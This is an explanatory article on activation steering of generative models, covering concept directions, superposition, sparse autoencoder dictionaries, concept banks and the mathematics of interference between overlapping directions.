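# Does steering a generative model need more concept directions than the model has dimensions?

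## Activations, concept directions and steering

A generative model is a neural network that produces text or images. People usually control one by rewording the prompt or training the model further. Steering instead changes the numbers inside the network while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. For example, it can make a film review warmer or a painted face older.

Most steering shifts a model's activations along a direction that represents a concept. The number of directions needed depends on the task. Controlling one behaviour may take very few, covering a fixed list of concepts takes more, and letting users name any concept is much harder.

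### What an activation is

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has an activation for each token, which is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width.

In a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, each layer reads the current activation and adds to it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs*, describe this running total as the residual stream, which gives every layer a direct path to the output. An edit at one layer therefore carries forward into all later layers.

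Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a width of 2,304, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Image models also have activations, one for each patch of the picture. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, which turns random noise into an image in one to four steps. The parts of the network they studied work on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, with 1,280 numbers per patch.

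Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space of d dimensions, or the arrow from the origin to that point. The rest of the subject needs only two operations on such vectors, addition and the inner product. The inner product, written u·v, multiplies matching entries and sums the results. It equals zero when the two vectors are at right angles, or orthogonal.

### Concepts as directions

Why should adding a vector to an activation change something as abstract as mood? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors in 2013: the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", as if one direction stood for gender. The current form of the hypothesis comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models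 of Superposition*. They write an activation h as a sum:

h = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_M v_M

Here M is the number of concepts, v₁ is the direction of the first concept, and s₁ is how strongly that concept is present on this token. On the word "merveilleux" in a French film review, the strengths for "French", "praise" and "cinema" might be large and nearly all the others zero. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so the strengths themselves can depend on the text in complicated, nonlinear ways.

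A concept direction is a vector v that strengthens a concept when added to h. A readout direction is a vector whose inner product with h estimates how strongly the concept is present. The two can be different vectors.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place numbers along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a concept without a linear direction doesn't rule out that other concepts have one.

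Whether a search finds a direction also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. One network in the survey was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts distinguished its black stones from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy, while readouts for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. An unsuccessful search may therefore mean only that the researcher's categories differ from the model's.

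Lee and colleagues also stress that a concept can be readable from an activation without the model using it to produce the output. Steering depends on the model using the concept. The weak version of the hypothesis is enough for steering if it holds for the concept and layer in question and later layers respond to the direction.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If the number of concept directions, M, is larger than d, some of them must overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference. Storing more concepts than dimensions in this way is called superposition, and it works because only a few concepts are active at once.

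Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, in orthogonal directions. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Directions are less crowded in a space with thousands of dimensions, because it can hold far more almost orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. The limit depends on how much error is tolerable when reading the concepts from the activations.

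Counting overlapping concept directions doesn't show that the concepts can be read back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires that a single decoding procedure recover each concept's strength to within a stated tolerance.

A neuron is one coordinate of the activation, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Both superposition and a plain rotation produce them, though people often confuse polysemanticity with superposition. For example, two concepts in two dimensions could have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first neuron rises by 0.6 per unit of the first concept and falls by 0.8 per unit of the second, so it responds to both. The inner product of the two directions is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so they are orthogonal, and each concept can be read back exactly.

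Shi and colleagues make the same point with a rotation of 45 degrees. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that we should expect polysemantic neurons wherever nothing ties concepts to the coordinate axes, as in the residual stream. So a polysemantic neuron is poor evidence that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation over examples that have a property minus the average over examples that lack it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, using activations at the adjective in template film reviews.

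As an example with invented numbers, suppose d = 2 and "wonderful" gives the activation (6, 4), "charming" gives (4, 4), "dreadful" gives (0, 2) and "boring" gives (2, 0). The positive pair averages (5, 4) and the negative pair averages (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction v = (0.8, 0.6).

Steering by addition then uses the formula

h′ = h + αv

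where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, apply exactly this edit with a difference of means, and choose α by trial. In an image model the amount can differ from patch to patch. Surkov and colleagues let a user draw a mask and add the direction only inside it.

Removing a concept calls for a different edit, projecting the direction out:

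h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

The fraction measures how much of v the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount, so h′·v is zero for every input. In the table, "reading" means the inner product with v.

| Adjective | Activation | Reading | After adding 5v | New reading | After projecting v out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (6, 4) | 7.2 | (10, 7) | 12.2 | (0.24, −0.32) |
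| charming | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (8, 7) | 10.6 | (−0.48, 0.64) |
| dreadful | (0, 2) | 1.2 | (4, 5) | 6.2 | (−0.96, 1.28) |
| boring | (2, 0) | 1.6 | (6, 3) | 6.6 | (0.72, −0.96) |

Adding 5v moves the two negative adjectives into the range where the positive ones began. It also moves the positive ones beyond any reading in the original data, which is one reason strong steering can damage the output.

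Projecting v out sets all four readings in the last column to zero, which is below neutral here. The point halfway between the two averages reads 3.9, and even "dreadful" started at 1.2, so every adjective now looks slightly worse than "dreadful" did originally. One remedy is to set the reading to its average over some dataset instead of to zero. Tigges and colleagues also describe this choice for switching off whole components of a network.

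Shi and colleagues point out that the difference of means can also miss a property that changes how activations spread without shifting their average. And it picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If the positive reviews were all in French, v would be partly a direction for French.

### Learned dictionaries and clamping

With a difference of means, someone has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being given any names. It is a small network that takes an activation h, turns it into a list z of N numbers, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

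Encoder: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets weak values to zero; one common choice keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. In the second part, S(z) measures how much of z is in use, for instance by counting the nonzero entries, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises using more. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

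Each column of W_dec is a vector of length d. The columns form the dictionary, and each entry consists of one column and the unit in z that activates it. Because the encoder detects concepts and the decoder writes them, Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder's vectors as the concept directions and do not expect the encoder's vectors to be clean concept directions. This is an example of a readout direction differing from a concept direction.

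Researchers fix the dictionary size N before training, and the dictionary is over-complete when N exceeds the model's dimension d. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses dictionary sizes including 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B, about seven times the model's 2,304 dimensions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists public dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 262,000 entries for Google's later Gemma 3 models.

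Researchers choose N greater than d because older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most d directions, which is too few if the model holds more than d concepts. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) attribute the decoder's linear form to the linear representation hypothesis and the choice of N greater than d to superposition. But when a decoder is over-complete, meaning it has more columns than dimensions, infinitely many lists z rebuild the same activation equally well. The sparsity requirement selects one of them.

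A dictionary also makes a new edit possible, clamping, which holds one entry at a set value whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen first compute the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. They then set entry f to the value α, run the decoder on the altered list and add e back, so that whatever the dictionary failed to capture passes through untouched. Since only one entry has changed, the whole procedure reduces to

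h′ = h + (α − z_f) w_f

where z_f is the entry's value before the edit and w_f is its column in the decoder. Clamping is therefore addition with an amount that varies from token to token. Where the entry is silent it adds the full α; where the entry already stands at α it does nothing.

Clamping an entry to zero is also milder than projecting its direction out. If z_f is already zero on a token, clamping changes nothing, whereas projection still removes the activation's component along w_f, including parts that belong to other, overlapping concepts.

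In 2024, researchers at Anthropic gave the most famous demonstration of steering with a dictionary. They amplified an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

### Concept banks

A concept bank is a stored set of concept directions from which a user can choose. The phrase comes from image classification. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) wanted to make a trained classifier's decisions understandable by basing them on concepts that people know, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in a skin lesion. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, fitted a linear classifier to separate the images with the concept from those without it, and kept the vector perpendicular to the boundary. These vectors formed the rows of the bank, one for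 each named concept. To measure a concept in a new image, they used the same fraction as in the projection formula above.

Those banks were small, with 8 concepts for skin lesions and 170 for everyday photographs. The definition of a concept bank does not require N to exceed d.

The vectors were also readout directions, fitted to detect concepts, whereas a steering bank needs vectors that work when added to the model's activations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists other ways to build a bank, including the difference of means and matrix factorisation, which finds directions that people label afterwards. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can also serve as a bank once its entries have labels, which is how some banks come to hold many thousands of directions.

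If a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, a bank of concept directions that covers them all would have to be huge. But people who steer models often get the behaviour they want with a single vector.

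## The argument for an over-complete concept bank, step by step

The case for a huge bank looks like simple counting. Write M for the number of concepts a model stores, d for its width and N for the number of entries in the bank:

1. The model stores M concepts, and M is larger than d.
2. Each concept has its own direction.
3. Controlling a concept requires that concept's direction.
4. So a bank that controls every concept needs at least M entries, which makes N larger than d.

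The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But "its own direction" has two meanings, and only one is plausible when M exceeds d. The claim that control requires the concept's own direction is also stronger than the algebra of steering supports.

### Where the argument comes from

The premises are older than the steering of language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word vectors, which give each word a single vector however many meanings it has. They proposed that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have had:

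v_tie ≈ α₁v_clothing + α₂v_draw + α₃v_fasten + …

In their mathematical model of text, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that meaning. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into made-up words, trained new vectors, and compared them with the predicted averages. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones) was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, when made-up words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

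Recovering the meanings of "tie" from its vector is harder, because infinitely many weighted sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues dealt with this by looking for a single dictionary of directions, shared by all words, such that every word vector was close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. For "tie", the best dictionary gave directions near words for clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, by mistake, opera singing. They found by experiment that about 2,000 directions worked best for their 300-dimensional word vectors. Runs from different random starting points found many of the same directions, and merging two dictionaries gave one of about the same size.

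So there was already a dictionary with nearly seven times as many entries as its space had dimensions, but its purpose was to describe words. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to describe, rather than steer, when they proposed finding an over-complete set of directions for a whole network. Their aim was to list every concept in a model so that people could rule out behaviours such as deliberate deception. They warned that it would be hard to know how many directions to look for, and that a serious attempt might need a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

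*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits their toy models with prompting the effort to apply dictionary learning to language models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) listed over-completeness among the four properties of the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders. They trained 256 of these autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, with dictionaries 8 and 32 times the model's width.

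Shi and colleagues state the counting step most clearly when they say that recovering more directions than a layer has dimensions requires a decomposition with more components than dimensions. This is true because each direction needs its own component. But it applies to recovering the directions a model uses, which is a different task from steering. They also point out that successful steering doesn't by itself show that concepts outnumber dimensions, so the inference fails in reverse too.

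The argument moves from description to control in papers such as *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which is about models that take both images and text. It argues that if concepts are linear, people can steer with linear algebra, so finding concept directions is essential. It then adds superposition, under which those directions outnumber the model's dimensions. Together, these claims make an over-complete bank look like a requirement for steering.

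### Different directions and independent directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. But suppose M is larger than d. What would it mean for each concept to have its own direction?

It could mean that no two concepts share a direction, or that no concept's direction is a weighted sum of the others (linear independence). A space of d dimensions can contain at most d linearly independent vectors, so if M exceeds d, at least M − d of the concept directions are weighted sums of the rest.

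Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as being in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix W are the concept directions. This happens exactly when the columns are linearly dependent. So the more concepts a model packs into a given width, the more of their directions can be formed by combining others.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), and purple is (1, 1). Purple has a different direction from red and blue, but a bank that holds only those two can produce it by adding them.

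Some concepts may also need more than one direction. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts that take several values, notes that most steering methods assume a single direction per concept, although recent work suggests that many concepts have several dimensions. A concept that fills a plane would take two entries in a bank instead of one, but the plane would still lie inside the same d dimensions.

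It's also possible to name far more concepts than a model has dimensions without learning any new directions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes each concept by a pattern over the model's existing coordinates, each marked positive, negative or unused. With d coordinates there are 3^d − 1 patterns, and the catalogues hold between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts. The tests that suppressed a concept measured the model's scores for possible outputs rather than fluent text, so the catalogues are better evidence about naming concepts than about steering with them.

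### Any edit fits in d directions

Adding a concept direction, projecting one out and clamping a dictionary entry all change the activation by some vector. Whatever the method, the change h′ − h is a list of d numbers. Take any d independent directions b₁, …, b_d. Then every possible change v has exactly one expression of the form

v = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_d b_d

The b's could be the coordinate axes or a suitable selection from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In a 16,384-entry dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, for example, at most 2,304 entries can be independent. At least 14,080 are therefore weighted sums of the others, and every edit would still be possible without them.

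Clamping, however, depends on each entry's current strength, z_f. Because of the encoder's threshold, these strengths are not weighted sums of one another, so a set of d directions doesn't reproduce them. For edits that depend on whether a concept is already present, a large dictionary supplies detectors as well as vectors.

A larger bank gives each concept its own name and each edit a short description. Someone who wants a more sarcastic reply can look up "sarcasm" and raise one number. With 2,304 unlabelled directions, the same edit might take 2,304 numbers, which nobody could choose by hand. Arora and colleagues' dictionary similarly describes a word with at most five labelled directions and their weights, while the raw vector takes 300 numbers.

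If the purpose of a concept bank is to name concepts, the number of entries depends on how finely people want to divide those concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) breaks steering vectors down into basis vectors with interpretable meanings. As the permitted number of basis vectors rose across four settings, the number that survived went from 7 to 8, 18 and then 33, and the concepts generally became finer. The paper treats the number as a setting to choose for the application. All four counts are far smaller than a model width in the thousands.

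At the other extreme, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* points out that a language model already contains a large labelled dictionary in its unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one vector of length d per token, and vocabularies are usually much larger than d, so this is an over-complete bank. Its size depends on how many tokens the designers chose, and would be the same even if the model stored few concepts.

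### Three directions in a plane

The difference between reaching an edit and naming it shows up with just three vectors. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to study how well three concepts can be read from two dimensions. As a made-up steering example, suppose that w₁ makes text more formal, w₂ more cheerful and w₃ more technical. The three vectors sum to zero, so w₃ = −w₁ − w₂.

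One bank has all three entries, and a smaller one has only "formal" and "cheerful". The table shows how a user would specify the same edits with each bank.

| Edit wanted | Vector added | Bank of three | Bank of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| More formal | (1, 0) | formal +1 | formal +1 |
| More technical | (−0.5, −0.866) | technical +1 | formal −1, cheerful −1 |
| More formal and more technical | (0.5, −0.866) | formal +1, technical +1 | cheerful −1 |
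| More of all three | (0, 0) | formal +1, cheerful +1, technical +1 | no edit |

Both banks add the same vector in every row, so the later layers receive the same input and produce the same output. But with the smaller bank, a user can ask for "more technical" only as "less formal and less cheerful", and would have to know the geometry to find that combination. With either bank, a user who wanted less formal and less cheerful text would get technical text.

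The last two rows show that labels in the larger bank aren't unique either. "More formal and more technical" is the same edit as "less cheerful", and raising all three strengths by the same amount has no effect. More generally, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that whenever there are more than d concept directions, different mixtures of concept strengths can produce the same vector.

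A preference for few entries, like the sparsity requirement in a sparse autoencoder, helps to choose between these descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the label a user picked best describes what happens to the text.

### When strengths can't be negative

The bank of two could produce "more technical" only with negative strengths. If negative strengths aren't allowed, two directions are no longer enough, and geometry then strictly requires more than d entries.

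The rule is common. The codes of sparse autoencoders contain only zeros and positive numbers, and so do the concept scores in the classifiers for which researchers first built concept banks. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* uses this to put the two on the same footing. For a set of directions D₁, …, D_N, the concept cone is the set of all vectors

v = a₁D₁ + a₂D₂ + … + a_N D_N, with every a_i at least zero

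A concept direction found by one method can be recovered from another method's dictionary if and only if it lies in that dictionary's cone. For example, purple lies in the cone of red and blue. "Technical" lies outside the cone of "formal" and "cheerful", which covers only the 120-degree wedge between them. Adding "technical" to the dictionary creates two more wedges, and the three together cover the whole plane.

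In general, d directions with non-negative strengths never cover everything. If the directions are orthogonal, they reach a quarter of the plane, an eighth of three-dimensional space and a fraction 1/2^d of a space with d dimensions. Choosing other directions doesn't solve the problem, and the proof is short. Suppose that d vectors did cover every direction. They would have to be independent, because fewer than d independent vectors can't fill the space. The opposite of the first vector would also have to be a non-negative sum:

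−v₁ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d

Moving everything to one side gives (1 + a₁)v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d = 0. The first coefficient is at least 1, so the vectors are dependent, a contradiction. Covering every direction therefore takes at least d + 1 vectors.

*On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (2015) shows that a set that covers every direction, and would stop doing so if any vector were removed, contains between d + 1 and 2d vectors. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) adds that such a set reaches 2d only when it consists of d independent directions and their opposites. For Gemma-2-2B, the range is 2,305 to 4,608. Any larger bank that covers every direction has entries that could be removed without losing coverage. So non-negativity can account for a bank up to twice the model's width, but not for dictionaries 8 or 32 times the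 width.

Even the one extra vector is needed only when strengths can't be negative and the bank must cover every direction. Most steering methods allow negative strengths, so a user can push the other way. A bank also rarely has to cover every direction. It only has to cover the directions of the concepts people want, which may all fit in the cone of fewer than d vectors. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* accordingly tests whether a dictionary's cone contains a set of human-labelled concepts, not whether it fills the space.

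Still, we have good reason to prefer positive strengths. When Arora and colleagues fitted their dictionary, most weights were non-negative, although the method did not require this. Their explanation is that the topics in use account for a word's appearances better than the topics not in use. For the same reason, "more technical" is a better label than "less formal and less cheerful".

### Does control need the exact direction?

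Every steering method we have considered so far uses the concept's own direction, either as a single entry in the bank or as a sum of entries. But a different vector might produce the same behaviour.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the standard approximation that a small edit αv changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If some nonzero vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves its effect unchanged, and infinitely many vectors steer as well as v, at least for small edits.

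Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion, using five traits such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, then added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the outputs, and the average difference in scores between the original and altered vectors was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Both are below 0.2, the threshold under which they consider a difference negligible.

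Cosine similarities between the difference of means and a vector from principal component analysis ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the output never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

The second comparison is less convincing than it looks, because two steered outputs will also score alike if neither vector has much effect. This may be true for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (the −0.54) and still gave similar scores. The algebra is also limited because J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

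Despite these doubts, control requires only a vector that has the right effect on the later layers, which is a weaker condition than matching the concept's own direction. Consistent with this, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't imply that every concept breaks down into unique orthogonal directions. A difference of means can also pick up other properties of its examples, so people often already steer with a vector that is only near the concept's direction.

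### One behaviour, a fixed list, or anything a user can name

The argument's conclusion is about controlling every concept in the model, which few people who steer models are trying to do. Its implications for them depend on what they want to control.

M counts everything the model stores, so we can't infer from it how many directions control a single behaviour. Storing the names of rivers, for example, doesn't increase the number of directions that control refusal or sentiment. That number may be one or several for a given behaviour, and only experiments on that behaviour can settle it.

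For a fixed list of K concepts, with one direction each, K entries are enough. The bank is over-complete only if K is larger than d, the model's width, and most lists are much shorter than that, including those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. If K is larger than d, the bank needs more than d labels, but its vectors still span at most d dimensions. One entry can also cover several concepts. Arora and colleagues note that English has far more word senses than their 2,000 directions, so they picked out a particular sense by combining a direction with the word's own vector.

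The argument is strongest when users can name any concept and expect the bank to have a ready-made entry for it. Such a bank needs more than d entries once there are more than d concepts people might name. This would be true even for a model without superposition, because people also name mixtures, such as purple. The size of the bank then depends on how many names people use, so the argument doesn't need premise 1.

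But this open-ended kind of control doesn't require a stored entry for every name. A system could gather examples and compute a difference of means when it receives a request. This avoids the need for a large bank but adds some work for each new concept. Some of the directions will still overlap once there are more than d, whether they are stored or computed on request.

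## How overlap between directions limits reading and steering

When concept directions overlap, each active concept adds error to the readings of others from an activation. This error stays manageable because few concepts are active at once. Such sparsity helps much less with steering, because pushing an activation along one concept's direction shifts the reading of every overlapping concept, including inactive ones.

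### Reading many concepts from few dimensions

Suppose that r_i is the readout direction for concept i. Applied to the activation h = s₁v₁ + … + s_M v_M, it gives

r_i·h = s_i (r_i·v_i) + Σ s_j (r_i·v_j), summed over every other concept j

If we scale each readout so that r_i·v_i = 1, the first term is the strength we want and the sum is interference. If at most k concepts are active, at most k terms of the sum are nonzero. The width needed to keep the interference small depends on the readout method and on which inputs it must work for.

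The best method doesn't rely on separate inner products. It searches all the lists of strengths that would produce h and picks the one with the smallest total absolute strength. This comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists from few measurements. For suitable directions, such as random ones, a width of order k log(M/k) lets the search recover every list with at most k active concepts exactly. ("Of order" means up to a constant factor.)

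A network layer can't run such a search in one step, but it can take inner products. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore ask in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* what width is enough if each concept has one fixed readout. They require an error below ε for every combination of at most k active concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log M is enough, and any arrangement of directions needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(M/k).

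The proof that k² log M dimensions are enough takes random directions whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d and uses each direction as its own readout. The inner product of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so it is rarely far from zero. Once d is a few times (k²/ε²) log M, with high probability no pair overlaps by more than ε/k, so any k overlaps add up to at most ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because the readouts may differ from the concept directions. Garg and colleagues put all the inner products r_i·v_j in an M-by-M table, whose rank is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of concepts contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are many such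 pairs, and that some concept's readout picks up more than ε/k of interference from each of at least 2k others. At least k of these shift the reading in the same direction, so switching on k of them and no other concepts produces an error above ε.

Adding a threshold to the readout doesn't change this result much. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order when each concept is either on or off and the readout only has to distinguish the two states.

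Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gets a much smaller width by requiring less. Vompa fixes the set of active concepts, draws the directions at random, and asks how likely the readings are to be accurate for that set. Without noise, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

which is of order k log M.

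| Reading method | Inputs it must work for | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest explanation | Every combination of k concepts | Order k log(M/k) is enough |
| One fixed linear readout per concept | Every combination of k concepts | Order k² log M is enough; order (k²/log k) log(M/k) is necessary |
| One fixed linear readout per concept | A given combination, with high probability | Order k log M is enough |

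These results are consistent. With random directions, each overlap is about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. On a typical input the signs partly cancel, so k overlaps add up to about √(k/d). In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total grows in proportion to k instead of √k. Keeping the error fixed then requires a width d proportional to k². The search avoids this requirement because it works out all the active concepts together and accounts for their overlaps.

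Suppose a model of width 4,096 represents 135,000 concepts, and readings can be off by up to 0.5, which is just accurate enough to tell a concept at strength 1 from an absent one. With a 1% chance of failure, the random construction of Garg and colleagues guarantees correct readings for every combination of up to 4 active concepts. Vompa's formula allows 29 active concepts for any one given combination, but some sets of 29 still fail badly. If the active concepts were the 29 that overlap most with an absent one, the absent concept would read about 1.7 instead of 0.

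Neither the combinations of concepts in real inputs nor the arrangement of directions in trained models is random. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps when the two concepts appear together but makes the concepts in "Christmas in July" harder to read. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural overlap, which reflects how the concepts are related, from incidental overlap.

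### Measured dictionaries and better readers

No clever arrangement of directions can do much better than a random one on average. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider N directions in d dimensions and any linear readouts that respond with 1 to their own concept. The average squared interference is at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1))

For N = 135,000 and d = 4,096, the square root of this minimum is 0.0154. Random directions give 0.0156.

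Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a language model's own layers. Even with the best possible linear readouts, the average squared interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum. Random sets of the same shapes were at most 0.05% above it. For sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model, interference was within 0.7% of the minimum, while for those trained on the real model it was higher at all ten layers tested. So in that model, at least, the extra interference seems to come from what the model learned.

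A set of directions can reach the minimum and still be badly arranged. For example, a set that contains every direction twice can reach it exactly, but nobody could tell which of two identical directions was active.

Standard sparse autoencoders read each concept with an inner product and a threshold, so the limits on linear reading apply to them. Vompa compared a standard autoencoder with versions that refine their estimates over several steps. The most successful, matching pursuit, finds the strongest concept, subtracts its contribution, and repeats. Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with each version's reconstruction and measured the increase in text-prediction error (cross-entropy loss). The increase was 0.100 for the standard version, 0.041 for 32 steps of matching pursuit, and 0.132 for 16 steps of a different refinement method, so whether extra steps help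 depends on the method.

### What a push does to other concepts

Steering adds αv_i to the activation. The reading of another concept j changes from r_j·h to

r_j·h + α(r_j·v_i)

The interference is the steering strength times one inner product. It doesn't depend on how many concepts are active, so sparsity doesn't reduce it.

Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and a bank of 135,000 random directions of length 1, and each concept is read by taking the inner product with its own direction. Two of these directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Among so many, the largest overlap with any given direction is by chance about 0.07 to 0.08. Moving ten units along one concept's direction therefore shifts the reading of a typical other concept by about 0.16 and that of the most affected one by about 0.7 to 0.8. About 185 concepts shift by more than half a unit.

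Each shift is small compared with the ten-unit push, but there are 135,000 of them. The sum of their squares is about N/d (33) times the square of the intended change.

Published dictionaries are much more crowded than this. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each of 100 entries and its nearest neighbour in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The average was 0.39 in a dictionary of 16,384 entries and 0.55 in one of 65,536, while random directions would give about 0.08 or 0.09. If the decoder's vectors were also the readouts, a ten-unit push on one of these entries would change its nearest neighbour's reading by about four or five units. Khan and colleagues chose entries that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, so other entries may be less crowded.

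Overlap can also make steering easier. For each entry, Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points, and entries with closer neighbours tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation between crowding and the push required was −0.55 in the larger Gemma-2-9B, but only −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered entries were also about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction. A likely explanation is that neighbours with a similar meaning add to the effect. The experiments didn't measure off-target effects, so we can't tell from them whether crowded entries also cause more unwanted changes.

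Cosine similarity between two concept directions is only a proxy for interference, which depends on r_j·v_i. For example, Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal vectors, add one long vector to every concept direction, and add another long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout. All the concept directions then point almost the same way, but the readouts still separate them. This is possible only because the vectors are long. If all the concept directions and readouts have lengths close to 1, the concept directions must be nearly orthogonal to be read accurately.

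### When a perfectly selective edit exists

Could a better vector than v_i avoid the side effects? A perfectly selective edit for concept 1 is a vector u that raises its reading and leaves every other reading alone:

r₁·u = 1, and r_j·u = 0 for every other j

Such a vector exists exactly when r₁ is not a weighted sum of the other readouts. If r₁ = c₂r₂ + … + c_N r_N, then an edit u that leaves all the other concepts unchanged can't move concept 1 either, because r₁·u = c₂(r₂·u) + … + c_N(r_N·u) = 0.

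If r₁ lies outside the span, we can split it into a part inside the span and a nonzero remainder q orthogonal to the span. The vector u = q/(q·q) is then orthogonal to all the other readouts, and its inner product with r₁ is 1.

An over-complete set usually fails this condition. In general position, any d of the readouts are linearly independent. At least d readouts remain after we exclude the target's, so they span the whole space, which includes the target's readout. Therefore, no perfectly selective edit exists for any concept.

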